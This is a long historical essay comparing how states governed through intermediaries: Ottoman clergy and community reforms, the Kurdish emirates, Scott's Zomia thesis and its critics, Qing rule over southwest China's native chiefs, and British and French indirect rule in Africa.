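The need for better information had made the clergy more powerful, because Mahmud's officials could learn who a Christian was only from other Christians. They had no independent check like the Spanish Crown's mercury sales in Mexico. But the clergy did not know everything. When the government told the Orthodox patriarch to make the guilds vouch for their members, the carpenters, butchers and tavern keepers did not come, and Mahmud called the resulting registers useless.

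In 1829 the government introduced lay headmen, called *muhtars*, to record births, deaths and moves in every neighbourhood of the capital. It let the patriarchs and the chief rabbi appoint the headmen for Christians and Jews. Smaller groups also gained official heads. The Latin Catholics, whose ancestors had been Catholic before Ottoman rule, received a recognised representative in 1827. The Armenian Catholics, whom the government allowed to return after French pressure in 1830, had a patriarch by 1834. The Jews then asked for the same treatment, and in 1835 the government formally recognised their chief rabbi. Ueno concludes that this recognition grew out of suspicion rather than imperial tolerance.

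The change restricted ordinary people's freedom of movement, since they now needed a clergyman's stamp to travel. The state still knew less about Christians than about Muslims. In 1844 a census of Istanbul counted 87,231 Muslim men in 496 neighbourhoods, or about 176 in each. The average Orthodox parish had about 910 men and the average Armenian parish about 1,440. One imam could know 176 men by sight, but no headman could know 1,440. The government had already complained in 1835 that people were settling, leaving and dying in non-Muslim districts without any record.

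### The edicts of 1839 and 1856

In November 1839, Sultan Abdülmecid issued the Edict of Gülhane, which promised security of life, honour and property, regular taxation and regular conscription to subjects of every religion. The government then replaced provincial tax farmers, who had bought the right to collect taxes, with salaried collectors. It set up councils alongside the collectors and, where non-Muslims lived, gave seats to bishops and lay notables. The collectors brought in too little money, and the tax farmers returned in 1842. For the time being, clergy and notables had gained a place in provincial government and lost almost nothing. Peasants might well have noticed no difference.

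The Reform Edict of February 1856, issued as the Crimean War was ending, was more specific. Britain and France, the sultan's allies against Russia, had pressed for it. Abdülmecid promised non-Muslims equal access to state schools and public office, and equality in taxation and military service. The state replaced the old poll tax with a fee for exemption from the army, so most non-Muslim men continued to pay and did not serve.

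Clergy had reason to be wary of the edict. The sultan confirmed their privileges but told the communities to review them, and he proposed replacing the dues that bishops collected with fixed salaries. Equality also ended an older ranking among non-Muslims. The statesman and historian Cevdet Pasha recorded that some Greeks, who had ranked first, complained of being put on a level with the Jews and said they had been content with the supremacy of Islam.

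In 1853, while Russia was claiming a right to protect the Orthodox, the government guaranteed the "religious privileges" of non-Muslims, which gave the clergy a legal argument they had lacked. Legal equality and this formal promise of separate treatment came within three years of each other. Ueno's earlier article *Religious in Form, Political in Content?* (2016) deals with the later struggles over the guarantee between officials and Armenian elites. Officials wanted to confine it to matters such as worship, and community leaders wanted it to cover as much as possible.

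### New courts and a common nationality

From the 1840s the government set up commercial and criminal courts outside the Islamic judiciary. In 1864 it began to organise a provincial network of such courts, known as the *nizamiye* courts. They applied state codes, some of French origin, and accepted testimony from people of any religion. Non-Muslims also served as judges, which gave lay notables a new kind of office.

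These courts let the state judge a Christian's theft, debt or land dispute directly. An Orthodox villager no longer needed his bishop to plead for him with the governor, and Ziver acknowledged in 1888 that judicial reform had reduced the clergy's part in criminal, land and tax cases. The clergy lost influence, though some of it had been over Muslim officials rather than the community's own law. Marriage and divorce stayed with the religious authorities. Inheritance remained in dispute, and in the 1880s and 1890s the Orthodox patriarchate fought officials over who could decide whether a Christian's will was valid.

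The nationality law of 1869 defined an Ottoman by descent, regardless of religion, and presumed that anyone living in the empire was Ottoman unless he could prove otherwise. An Ottoman who wanted another nationality needed the government's permission. Embassies gave local Christians and Jews papers that freed them from Ottoman courts and some taxes. The law was aimed mainly at this practice, known as foreign protection, and merchants with such papers had the most to lose.

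Before the nationality law, officials often relied on the churches to establish who was an Ottoman subject. When Orthodox headmen certified property sales in Istanbul, some citizens of Greece bought land illegally. The patriarchate then took over the certificates because it held the family records. The nationality law weakened the churches' monopoly in principle by giving everyone a tie to the state that did not depend on a church. In the constitution of 1876, Sultan Abdülhamid II declared all his subjects Ottomans and equal before the law and kept the privileges of the religious communities, but he suspended the constitution fourteen months later.

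### Communities with written constitutions

The review that Abdülmecid had ordered led the Orthodox, the Armenians and the Jews to write regulations for their own government in the 1860s, and the state added these to its code of law. The Armenian text, which its supporters called a national constitution, had a first version in 1860 and a final one in 1863. It created an assembly of 140 members, with 80 laymen and 20 clergymen from Istanbul and 40 members from the provinces, where most Armenians lived.

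Laymen gained most from this. Bishops now had to share power over budgets, schools and appointments with them, and the Armenian bankers who had long dominated the patriarchate had to share it with elected tradesmen and professionals. The state gained a text it had approved and could hold a community to. Men who paid the community's taxes gained a vote, and in each Armenian parish they elected a board to run local affairs.

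An elected board could obstruct a community member as effectively as a bishop could. In 1861 two Armenians in the Beşiktaş district of Istanbul applied to their parish board for the certificate they needed to sell their house to a Protestant. The house stood opposite an Armenian school, and several neighbours wrote to the board because they feared that Protestants would try to convert the children. The board asked the patriarchate for instructions, and the sale was delayed. The board denied that the buyer's religion was the reason. Either way, the sellers could not complete an ordinary transaction under state law until their community had dealt with their application.

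### The end of the Kurdish emirates

Muslim rulers lost autonomy in the same decades. When the Ottomans won eastern Anatolia from Safavid Iran in the early sixteenth century, they let Kurdish princes keep hereditary rule over mountain districts in return for loyalty and troops. In the most privileged districts, the treasury did not survey the land or grant estates to its own cavalrymen, so the central government did not know what the land produced.

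Mahmud abolished the Janissaries, the old infantry corps, and rebuilt the army, which then removed the princes one after another. Muhammad of Soran surrendered in 1836 and Bedir Khan of Bohtan in 1847, and the Baban family lost Sulaymaniyah around 1850. Governors from Istanbul replaced them. Bedir Khan's forces had massacred Assyrian Christians in the Hakkari mountains, and British and French protests hastened his fall, but the policy of removing the princes began before those protests.

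Ottoman officials found it easier to defeat the princes than to govern in their place. The anthropologist Martin van Bruinessen has argued that nobody was left with enough authority to settle quarrels between tribes, and that religious sheikhs gradually took over this role. Armenian villagers often paid tribal chiefs as well as the state. Antaramian describes Armenian reformers who wanted a stronger central government because they hoped it would free peasants from the local powers that lived off them.

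### How much equality was to blame

The Kurdish princes were already Muslims, so they did not lose their lands because of a law of religious equality. Imams in Istanbul also gave up duties to the new headmen, apparently without much resistance. Centralisation was reducing the power of intermediaries of every religion, and the Christian clergy would probably have lost some of their power even if the empire had never promised equality.

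The dates also suggest that equality was not the main force, because the clergy kept the certificate work well after 1856. In 1858 the government discovered that the Orthodox patriarchate had farmed the work out to contractors who charged very high fees and skipped the checks. Officials said that an exception for non-Muslims was improper, but they still left the patriarchates to verify the documents because few Christian headmen could write Turkish in the Arabic script. They did not seriously try to move the task to the municipality until around 1878. By then the empire had lost a war with Russia and much of the Balkans, and feared Bulgarian, Greek and Armenian political movements. The attempt failed because the patriarchates demanded compensation that the treasury could not afford.

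In his report, Ziver argued for halving the clergy's "harmful influence" because he thought they were stirring up national feeling and dealing secretly with foreign consuls. Seven months later, the interior ministry made a similar proposal but gave equality as the reason. Equality was a respectable argument for something officials wanted for security reasons. It was still effective, because it made every special arrangement look like an injustice to somebody else.

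One example is the dispute over Armenian headmen. Parish boards had traditionally chosen them, paid them and kept their seals. In the 1880s the municipality insisted that residents elect the headmen directly and that the government appoint them, as the general law required. The patriarchate replied in 1891 that the Armenian constitution was also state law and gave the same duties to the boards. The cabinet rejected this argument and said that Armenian parishes should follow the same method as Muslim neighbourhoods. The rule was worded neutrally, but it took powers from the Armenian parishes' elected boards, and Muslim neighbourhoods had no such boards.

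Community members did not always side with their clergy. In 1883 the Armenian patriarchate asked the municipality to dismiss a headman, Mgrdich Ağa, and his parishioners petitioned to keep him. In 1900 the Jews of Piripaşa, in the Hasköy quarter, elected their own congregation head without telling the acting chief rabbi, and officials supported them. Such people had gained a way to bypass their leaders by appealing to officials. These cases are few, and officials had good reason to record the petitions that suited them, but the cases suggest that not everyone lost when the clergy did.

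Foreign intervention both helped and harmed the communities. Fear of it made officials cautious, as in 1890, when the Orthodox patriarchate went on strike over its privileges. The patriarchate closed churches and stopped issuing the certificates its members needed to transfer property, and the government compromised that autumn. But each intervention strengthened the suspicion that Christians were a foreign party inside the empire. Nationalism also divided communities from within. In 1870 the sultan authorised a separate Bulgarian church for Orthodox Christians who wanted autonomy from Greek bishops, which drew away much of the patriarchate's Balkan flock.

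Legal equality by itself probably weakened the clergy's power over individuals more than it weakened communities' ability to live by their own rules. Communities kept separate schools, worship and marriage law for decades under equal citizenship, and religious courts still decide marriages in Lebanon and Israel, which both inherited the practice from the Ottomans.

During the First World War, a nationalist government that had just lost most of its European territory and was fighting Russia destroyed the Armenian communities of Anatolia by deportation and mass killing. Antaramian suggests that the empire had little incentive to keep its side of the partnership once it no longer needed Armenian institutions to hold itself together. But being needed had never been a strong protection. In 1821 the government executed the Orthodox patriarch while it was relying on his church to identify its Christian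 subjects.

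## The highlands of Southeast Asia and southwest China

Ottoman officials found the Kurdish mountains easier to conquer than to govern. Scott (2009), in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, uses a similar difficulty to explain two thousand years of history in Zomia, a much larger upland region that runs from central Vietnam to north-eastern India and includes much of four provinces of south-west China. The scholar Willem van Schendel coined the name from a word for highlander in several languages of the India–Burma border. As Scott defines it, Zomia covers about 2.5 million square kilometres and has 80 to 100 million inhabitants from minority groups.

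People in the valleys have often regarded the hill peoples as survivors from an earlier age who never learned to grow irrigated rice or live under a king. Scott thinks most hill people descend from people who left the valleys to escape taxes, forced labour, conscription, slavery and epidemics. He argues that valley states lacked the resources to govern the hills and, more boldly, that the hill peoples settled there and organised their lives so as to stay ungoverned. The first claim could be true even if hardly anyone had fled uphill.

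### The cost of moving rice

Every premodern court had to feed officials, craftsmen and soldiers who grew no food, and it could not bring grain from far away by land. A team of oxen pulling a cart of grain over flat ground eats the equivalent of its load within 250 kilometres, and it also has to eat on the way home. Scott puts the effective range of a kingdom on level land with good roads at around 300 kilometres. Moving goods by water was far cheaper. By one calculation, sea transport in thirteenth-century Europe cost a twentieth as much as land transport. Burmese kings on the Irrawaddy therefore controlled towns well downriver more easily than the Shan Hills just east of their capitals.

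Hills slowed soldiers and tax collectors as well as grain. In January 1892, during the dry season, a British lieutenant named C. Ainslie crossed the eastern Shan states with a hundred military policemen and mules to find out which chiefs were loyal. He averaged about 13 kilometres a day, whereas a person can usually walk 24 on flat, dry ground. He noted that the rains would close the route.

Slow travel shrinks a ruler's territory disproportionately, because area depends on the square of distance. If a ruler's range falls by half in every direction, the area within it falls to a quarter. Around the Shan town of Mung Yang, a walker needs three days to cover a distance that would take a day and a half or two days on flat ground. Travel is easier on some sides of the town than others, and Scott estimates that a small state there would control less than a third of the area it could control on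 a plain.

### Crops and people that were hard to tax

Irrigated rice suited rulers because it fed many people from a small area and grew in the same fields every year. It was easy to see and ripened all at once, so a collector could estimate the harvest beforehand and an army could seize it on arrival. Hill farmers more often practised shifting cultivation, in which they cleared a patch of forest, planted it for a few seasons and moved on. They grew hill rice and root crops, and also hunted and gathered in the forest. An official who wanted a share had to find the scattered fields and then carry away produce that was heavy for its value and soon spoiled.

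Rulers also struggled to keep their subjects. In 1600 Southeast Asia had about 5.5 inhabitants per square kilometre, against roughly 35 in India and China, so a family with a harsh lord could usually find land elsewhere. In 1598 and 1643, Burmese kings ordered soldiers to stay in their homes near the court and ordered palace guards to farm when off duty. Scott takes such orders as a sign that people kept leaving. If he is right, a king who demanded too much lost subjects, so the open frontier gave some protection even to people who stayed in the valleys.

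Scott extends the argument to almost everything about hill society. Many hill villages had no permanent chief, families could change their ethnic identity within a generation, and most hill peoples had no writing. He interprets all of this as a defence against being ruled. In a village without a chief, a conqueror had nobody to appoint as an intermediary, and people with no written history could more easily change their account of who they were. In his account, hill peoples still traded with the valleys. They sold gemstones, aromatic woods and medicines, which were valuable enough to justify a long journey on foot.

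### Why the account stops around 1950

Scott warns that his analysis makes little sense after the Second World War. By then governments had railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters, which he calls "distance-demolishing technologies". An army supplied by truck over a road did not have to choose between feeding its oxen and feeding its soldiers. He writes that weak valley states had tolerated some autonomy in the hills when they had little choice, but brought hill peoples under routine administration wherever they could.

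Governments used settlers as well as officials. In the 1950s and 1960s Vietnam ran a "Campaign for Fixed Cultivation and Fixed Residence" and another to "Clear the Hills by Torchlight". Many farmers moved uphill from the crowded plains, some on their own initiative and some sent by governments, and they gradually came to outnumber the original inhabitants. Thailand encouraged the Lahu, one of the hill peoples, to become Thai-speaking Buddhists and loyal subjects of the king.

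Hill communities seem to have lost their autonomy as soon as rulers' reach improved, but the rulers' aims changed in the same decades. Industrial economies needed the hills' copper, timber and hydroelectric sites. Governments had also adopted the idea that a state must control its territory right up to the border, whereas older kingdoms had let their authority fade with distance. Roads made the hills cheaper to govern, and the new aims made governments willing to spend more on it, so it is hard to say how much of the change the roads alone would have caused.

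China's occupation of Tibet in 1951 suggests that a sufficiently determined government could overcome the old difficulties of moving supplies through mountains. Within six months the advance force in Lhasa was close to starving. The government shipped 3,000 tons of rice to Calcutta and sent it over the mountains by mule. It also brought food from the north on 26,000 camels, more than half of which died or were injured. Where a government was less determined or had fewer resources, the hills remained a refuge for longer. Communist and Karen rebels held out until 1975 in the Pegu Yoma, a range of modest hills in the middle of Burma's rice plain.

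### The Qing and the native chiefs

More than two centuries before the occupation of Tibet, the Qing dynasty tried to bring much of south-west China under direct rule without any new means of transport. Chinese dynasties had long governed the region through native chiefs, called *tusi*, who held imperial ranks and titles and passed their positions to their heirs. As long as a chief kept order and stayed loyal, the court seldom interfered in his domain.

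The Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1723 to 1735, approved a policy called *gaitu guiliu*, roughly "reforming the native and returning to the regular". Officials deposed hereditary chiefs in Guizhou, Yunnan, Guangxi, Hunan and Sichuan, and turned their lands into ordinary districts. The court justified this by saying that the chiefs oppressed their people. It also expected imperial law and Confucian teaching to replace local custom in time, and the government wanted copper from north-eastern Yunnan for its coinage.

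Ortai, the governor-general who directed much of the work, held out the hope of a reward or a minor post to chiefs who handed over their seals of office, and sent armies against those who refused. Many people resisted even after their chief had gone. In Wumeng, in north-eastern Yunnan, officials removed the ruler by 1727, but the inhabitants rebelled in 1730 and Ortai's troops killed large numbers of them.

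In south-eastern Guizhou most of the Miao, a group of peoples related to the Hmong, had no chiefs to depose, so the Qing had to build an administration from nothing. Ma (2007) traced how policy there evolved in *Lun Yongzheng chao kaipi qian dongnan Miaojiang zhengce de yanbian*, and found that conciliation worked but that attempts to open the territory usually ended in armed force. In 1735 the Miao rose against the new officials and their demands for tax and labour. The general Zhang Guangsi put the rising down the following year, and by the official count his troops destroyed more than a thousand villages.

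The next emperor, Qianlong, kept the garrisons but cancelled taxes in the newly conquered Miao districts and ordered that the Miao settle disputes among themselves by their own customs. The Miao thus recovered part of their legal autonomy after the state had mapped their territory and stationed troops in it. Qianlong showed restraint, since he could have insisted on imperial law, but the rising had shown him that doing so risked another war.

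Officials had disagreed about the policy from early on. By January 1728, according to *Empire in the Southwest* (2010), civil and military officials in four provinces were calling the abolition of the chiefs "senseless" and "wantonly destructive of life and property". They served the same emperor as Ortai and worked in the same mountainous terrain, so they were mainly disputing whether the state should remove the chiefs rather than whether it could.

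The Qing left some chiefs in place. Ortai himself favoured keeping them in Yunnan beyond the Mekong, where malaria killed soldiers from the north and the border with Burma was close. In 1729 the court took the part of Sipsong Panna east of the river for a new prefecture and left the western part to its hereditary ruler. In north-western Guizhou, Yi headmen kept some local authority after their overlords had gone, but the priests who had helped those overlords govern lost standing.

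Headmen were not always popular with the people under them. The Zhongjia, another people of Guizhou, rebelled in 1797. *The Nanlong Uprising of 1797* quotes their rallying cry, "Heaven will exterminate the Han Chinese, native headmen, and imperial troops". Local intermediaries were still governing villages seventy years after the reforms, and the rebels counted them as part of the state.

Distance and disease help explain where the Qing stopped, which fits Scott's account. They explain less well why the campaign began in the 1720s, because the mountains were just as steep a century earlier. The main change was that the court wanted direct rule more and was willing to spend more to get it.

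### The evidence for flight to the hills

In a long review titled *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, Victor Lieberman (2010), a historian of Burma, disputed both the book's facts and its larger argument. He found no Burmese-language sources in the notes, and counted citations of only four orders from a collection of more than 10,000 Burmese royal orders that was available to readers of English. He also noted that Scott had dated an 1827 revolt at Vientiane to the late nineteenth century, and Chiang Mai's loss of independence, which happened in 1558, to the eighteenth.

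Slips of this kind do little harm to the main argument, but Lieberman's objection about distance is more serious. The last Burmese dynasty obtained large rice levies from Lower Burma, 700 kilometres from its capitals and more than twice Scott's proposed limit of 300 kilometres. The rice presumably came up the Irrawaddy, and Scott does say that rivers extended a state's range, but Lieberman replies that Scott never accounted for this in his limit. Both can be right, because a king who could draw rice from the distant delta was stronger than Scott suggests, but the river did not help him supply troops in the Shan Hills.

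Lieberman's own research found that the periods of collapse between dynasties were far shorter than the dynasties themselves, and that they grew shorter as institutions improved. He therefore also rejects the picture of valley states as brief interruptions in a mostly stateless history. If he is right, the valleys had durable governments for centuries while the hills stayed largely outside their administration. Weak or short-lived government would then explain less of the hills' autonomy, which makes the importance of terrain easier to see.

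Lieberman's findings most weaken the claim about flight. He found only a handful of reliable cases of people moving from the lowlands of Southeast Asia into the hills. Some of the book's other examples describe moves from one hill district to another, and some come from sources that never mention hills. Several major hill peoples, including the Hmong and the Lahu, did come from China, but mostly late. The reference work he relies on dates substantial migration into the peninsula to the 1860s through the 1890s. One of the earliest dated movements he found in the book followed a failed Lahu revolt in 1807.

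A few centuries of migration from China cannot support Scott's claim that two thousand years of flight account for most of the people in the hills. Scott does name the Chinese state as the one that most hill peoples were avoiding, and some plausibly left because of the violence of the Qing campaigns.

Hill customs also do not show by themselves that anyone was hiding from a state. Lieberman compares the hills with New Guinea, where outside traders and slavers had little or no effect on the interior. People there also lived in small political groups and farmed without kings, though they had no neighbouring state to escape. Shifting cultivation makes sense wherever land is plentiful and labour is scarce. It may have kept tax collectors away even if nobody adopted it for that purpose.

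Archaeologists have raised a different difficulty. Leadbetter and Sastrawan's *Do mountains kill states?* describes highland societies in Cambodia, central Java and the northern Philippines, and finds that such places could support towns, irrigated rice and large political organisations. Scott allows for some of this, since he treats the potential for concentrated grain farming as more important than altitude and mentions the highland states of the Andes. Still, living on a mountain did not guarantee that a community governed itself, because some mountain communities had highland rulers.

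### Raids and payments in Assam

Hill peoples also had reasons to seek out the valleys. Wouters (2012), in *Keeping the Hill Tribes at Bay*, tested the argument on the western edge of Zomia, in what is now north-eastern India. The Ahom, who had come over the hills from Upper Burma and Yunnan in 1228, built a kingdom in the fertile Brahmaputra valley that lasted until the early nineteenth century. Their hill neighbours came down to trade salt for food and to seize grain, tools, weapons and people.

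When the Ahom army marched into the hills to punish a raid, it often found the village empty. The soldiers recovered some of the stolen goods and burned the houses, but the inhabitants later returned and rebuilt them. The kingdom eventually tried payment instead. Under an arrangement called *posa*, in use by the reign of Pratap Singh (1603–1641), certain villages at the foot of the hills owed goods and labour to particular hill groups, which promised to stop raiding. The king reduced the villages' taxes in return. The British later replaced several of these dues with annual cash payments.

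Wouters also examined hill communities' origin stories. Some describe ancestors who came down from other hills, lived for a time on the plains and went up again, while others place the first people on a mountain. He found few that describe an escape from a valley state. He concedes that such stories leave things out and serve the interests of those who tell them, so they are weak evidence for what happened centuries ago. But they do count against the idea that people throughout the region share a memory of flight.

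Scott acknowledged raiding and trade, but Wouters gives them a much larger role and describes hill peoples who often tried to get a share of what the state had. Some exercised authority over plains villagers, who may have experienced hill autonomy as one more set of demands. In the nineteenth century, a tea planter met an Assamese woman whom raiders had captured about fifty years earlier and sold to another community.

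The Ahom case nonetheless supports the claim about rulers. The kingdom was long-lived, with a superior army and a strong motive to control its neighbours, but it chose to pay them because it could not hold the ground where they lived. The British had greater resources but made a similar calculation. Lord Dalhousie, as governor-general of India, opposed taking the hills because possession would be "as costly as it would be unproductive". Much the same reasoning seems to have kept the chiefs of upland Orissa in place.

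### States that preferred not to govern

High costs cannot explain why governments also neglected people who lived nearby. Slater and Kim (2015) argue in *Standoffish States* that a state's first aim is to prevent political challenges, and that raising as much revenue as possible comes second. A state may therefore decline to count or administer people who seem harmless or too troublesome. It may leave them to local strongmen, set groups against each other, attack them or drive them out. Slater and Kim tested this on armed rebellions, where a government would seem to have the strongest reasons to identify everyone.

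In British Malaya, hundreds of thousands of ethnic Chinese farmed without legal title on the edge of the jungle. Their settlements had grown during the Japanese occupation of 1942–45, when many fled repression in the cities. Colonial officials knew about the settlements and did little. When the Malayan Communist Party drew support from them for an armed revolt, the British declared an emergency in June 1948 and relied at first on soldiers and police. The government also began issuing identity cards that year, but it brought almost no schools, clinics or ordinary administration to the squatters.

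By February 1950 the British were losing ground. They began moving the squatters into guarded settlements called New Villages, which Slater and Kim compare to prison camps. Officials would have preferred to deport many of the inhabitants but could not do so on that scale. A 1949 government report had already concluded that the campaign needed effective administration, with police stations, schools and health services. Little of this reached the New Villages until 1952, after guerrillas had assassinated the high commissioner, Sir Henry Gurney. The administration that followed became a famous model for defeating insurgencies, but the British had adopted it reluctantly after cheaper methods failed.

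The Philippine government did less against the Huks, a communist-led peasant movement based mainly in Central Luzon, a rice-growing plain within easy reach of Manila. In 1946 it gave 5,000 machine guns to provincial and municipal police controlled by local landowners. After the rebellion worsened, the defence minister Ramon Magsaysay disbanded the landowners' private guards and brought the armed forces under one command. Once the government had beaten the Huks, it withdrew from the countryside. It left most local power with the landowners even though the land was flat, the crops were visible and it had faced an armed enemy.

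These cases count against Scott's statement that modern governments of every kind have sought to standardise and absorb the people outside their administration. They are weaker evidence against his account of earlier centuries, which Slater and Kim hardly discuss. A Burmese king in 1600 wanted more taxpayers and soldiers but could not afford to collect them from the hills. The argument from incapacity holds up well for rulers like him, even though the story of mass flight does not. By the mid-twentieth century, a government might have the trucks and aircraft to reach a community but see no reason to administer it.

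Slater and Kim's clearest example of a state that fought people without trying to govern them is independent Burma. Karens, one of the country's largest minorities, held senior posts in its army in early 1948. That May the government began to purge Karen units, and many of the soldiers joined a rebellion for a separate state. The army had known who these men were and commanded them, but the purge turned them into enemies it could no longer identify. The purge is better evidence of what the government wanted than its later failure to administer the hills, which may have been due to weakness, since Slater and Kim also describe a civilian bureaucracy that could barely collect revenue.

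From the 1960s the army used a strategy called the Four Cuts, which aimed to deprive rebels of food, money, intelligence and recruits. Soldiers emptied whole areas because they could not tell rebels from other villagers, and drove many of the inhabitants into Thailand or Bangladesh. Precolonial kings had raided the hills to capture subjects, whereas this army wanted the people gone. Governing a mountain village requires resident officials and regular supplies for them, but soldiers can burn it in a day and leave. Slater and Kim cite a conservative estimate that these campaigns killed 500,000 frontier inhabitants in four decades.

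## British and French rule in Africa

The Burmese army could burn a mountain village but had no means of administering it. European powers in Africa faced a similar problem after the conquests of the late nineteenth century. Small forces with modern guns defeated kingdoms, but the colonial governments that followed had hardly anyone to send into the countryside. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, counted barely 3,000 European administrators for nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies south of the Sahara in the late 1930s.

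Many African rulers, courts and systems of land tenure survived British and French rule, as expected if a ruler's incapacity protects communities. But colonial administrators still needed people to collect taxes, settle disputes and find labour for the roads. The men they chose sometimes gained powers over their neighbours that nobody in the area had held before.

### How few administrators there were

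Richens counted only the Europeans who governed provinces and districts, such as district officers and their assistants. He left out soldiers, doctors, engineers and department staff in the colonial capitals. Most of his British figures come from the survey of Africa that Lord Hailey, a retired Indian civil servant, published in 1938. For other colonies he used government staff lists, and he compared the totals with colonial population estimates.

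| Colony | Colonial power | Africans per administrator, late 1930s |
|---|---|---|
| French Congo | France | 5,843 |
| Northern Rhodesia (Zambia) | Britain | 12,551 |
| Senegal | France | 14,842 |
| Belgian Congo | Belgium | 15,084 |
| Kenya | Britain | 18,697 |
| Gold Coast (Ghana) | Britain | 39,219 |
| Nigeria | Britain | 56,428 |
| Rwanda | Belgium | 67,108 |
| Upper Volta (Burkina Faso) | France | 83,070 |
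| Niger | France | 203,076 |
| All French colonies | | 25,209 |
| All British colonies | | 37,374 |

These figures are less precise than they look. Several colonies had never held a proper census, and Richens quotes a warning from the time that any calculation from such population figures was largely an informed guess. Some administrators on the lists were ill or on leave. Counting names is also error-prone. For Nigeria in 1920, Richens found 265 administrators where the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene had reported 331. In the Belgian Congo, earlier writers had counted 316 officials but overlooked 412 junior European agents, which more than doubled the apparent number of Africans per administrator. Errors of this size could change the order of colonies close together in the table, but they cannot explain a gap of nearly thirty-five to one between Niger and the French Congo.

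The number of administrators depended heavily on money, because each colony had to pay for its own government. In eight British colonies, the number rose by a quarter between 1925 and 1930, then fell by about 5 per cent in the Depression. It also depended on what the colonial power wanted. Colonies where settlers and companies took land or needed African labour had more administrators than those where Africans grew export crops on their own farms. After allowing for such differences, Richens found no clear difference in staffing between British, French and Belgian colonies.

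A district officer responsible for 50,000 people could not have governed them in detail, even if he had wanted to. His incapacity resulted largely from the indifference of ministers in London and Paris, who could have paid for more officers but chose not to. They had little interest in running African villages and even less in paying for it.

### The emirates of Northern Nigeria

The best-known form of indirect rule in Africa began in Northern Nigeria, which Frederick Lugard conquered for Britain between 1900 and 1903. Most of its people lived in Muslim emirates, which already had written law, courts and tax collectors. *Hegemony on a Shoestring* (Berry, 1992) describes these institutions as almost ideally suited to British purposes. Most of the ruling Fulani aristocracy accepted British supremacy, and in return the British confirmed their authority.

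An emir governed through district and village heads, who collected the taxes. Part of the money went to the colonial government and the rest to a native treasury, which paid the salaries of the emir, his judges and his police. In the late 1940s Zaria's treasury received £74,000 from the general tax after paying the government's share, plus £10,000 from a cattle tax and £5,000 from court fees. Native courts applied Islamic law to most disputes between Africans.

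Each province had a senior British official called the Resident, who was officially the emir's adviser, but an emir could seldom ignore him safely. The Resident inspected the treasury's accounts and could review the courts' decisions. Lugard reserved the powers to legislate, impose taxes and raise troops to the colonial government. The government also approved each new emir and could depose him. During the conquest, Lugard replaced several emirs who had resisted.

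The British also overrode customs they considered intolerable. They banned slave raiding and slave markets, and stopped the courts from sentencing people to mutilation or stoning. But Lugard promised not to interfere with Islam, and his successors kept Christian missionaries out of most of the emirates for decades. The British could easily have admitted missionaries, so keeping them out was an act of restraint, though its main purpose was to avoid a religious revolt.

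An emir lost his independence in war and diplomacy but often became stronger at home. Before the conquest he had to worry about rival princes, neighbouring states and his overlord, the sultan of Sokoto. Afterwards British troops protected him from all of them, and from his own subjects, as long as he satisfied the Resident.

### Lugard's doctrine and the shortage of money

Lugard turned this arrangement into a general theory in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, published in the early 1920s. He argued that Britain held its colonies for the benefit of both Africans and the wider world, and that Africans would progress best under their own rulers with British guidance. On this view, Britain had chosen indirect rule on principle.

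Berry argues that most colonial governments ruled through Africans, whether or not they had a theory about it, mainly because they were short of money and staff. The British Treasury was reluctant to subsidise African colonies, and African clerks and chiefs cost much less than European officials. She says early officials dealt with each area as they found it, sometimes ruthlessly, and she dates the move towards a common doctrine to about the end of the First World War.

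Events in Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland, now Zambia and Malawi, support her order of events. The British formally introduced indirect rule there in 1929 and 1933 respectively. The sociologist Karen Fields, whom Richens cites, argued that this changed little in practice, and that officials had relied on African authorities even more earlier, when there were fewer officials. The French also used local rulers, without relying on Lugard's doctrine. In 1902 the French officer Hubert Lyautey recommended keeping existing chiefs and institutions as far as possible, and leaving them to run the police and collect taxes.

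The doctrine did influence later policy. By the 1920s it was a standard model that officials tried to reproduce in societies that had nothing like an emir. It may also have protected the emirs when more staff became available. Between 1938 and 1960 the number of administrators rose from 185 to 324 in southern Nigeria, but only from 187 to 243 in the more populous north. The British could have used the larger service to govern the emirates more directly, but mostly did not. Their satisfaction with the emirs' work may explain this equally well, and by the late 1950s Britain was preparing to leave.

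### Kings under the British and the French

Britain and France both ruled Africa with few administrators, but they had different ideas about how to govern colonies. If a shortage of administrators alone had protected African rulers, those rulers should have lasted about equally well in both empires.

About two-thirds of the precolonial polities under British rule in Africa still had an indigenous ruler at independence, compared with about one-third under French rule, according to *Continuity or Change?* (Müller-Crepon 2020). Müller-Crepon used an encyclopedia of African states to trace each polity's line of rulers from the European takeover until the line ended or the colony became independent. Neupert-Wentz and Müller-Crepon (2023), in *Traditional institutions in Africa*, put the number of polities at 124.

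In the appendix to *Continuity or Change?*, Müller-Crepon reports that the encyclopedia's entries were not significantly longer for polities under British rule, and that it did not record significantly more polities in British territories. This matters because more thorough coverage of those territories would have undermined the result.

Müller-Crepon's list can show a royal line as surviving through years when the colonial power had removed its monarch. It has the Asante kingdom lasting from 1896 until Ghana's independence in 1957, although the British exiled its king in 1896 and did not restore the kingdom until 1935. It also has Madagascar's line lasting until 1960, although the French abolished the monarchy in 1897. The error over Madagascar makes French rule look gentler than it was, and the Asante entry does the same for British rule. Neither is likely to explain so large a difference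 between the empires.

Müller-Crepon gives three reasons for the difference. French governments followed a centralised administrative plan, held a republican ideology that aimed to transform society, and had more administrative resources. The first two are matters of will, but the third is a matter of capacity. On Richens's figures, the French had about 50% more administrators per head than the British, so the comparison does not completely separate will from capacity.

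Variation within the French empire suggests that capacity did matter. In Niger and Upper Volta, where administrators were fewest, the rulers of Damagaram, Wagadugu and Yatenga lasted until 1960. In Senegal, which had far more administrators for its population, the kingdoms of Kayor, Baol and Dyolof had all ended by 1900. But the staffing figures date from decades later, and Senegal was France's oldest colony in the region. The French may also have sent few administrators to Upper Volta because its kings were still useful.

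Colonial governments needed far fewer people to depose a king than to do his work. The French often divided a kingdom into cantons under chiefs whom they appointed and could dismiss, but they still relied on those chiefs to collect taxes and recruit labour. Michael Crowder, a historian of West Africa, insisted in *Indirect Rule* (1964) that British and French rule through chiefs differed fundamentally. Richens puts more weight on the practical problems that administrators in both empires shared. ACCORD's *Mission to Civilise* describes a later shift in French West Africa towards a more indirect style, in which officials presented themselves as protectors of local cultures. It seems that policy largely determined whether a dynasty survived, but that both empires had too few staff to govern villages without African intermediaries.

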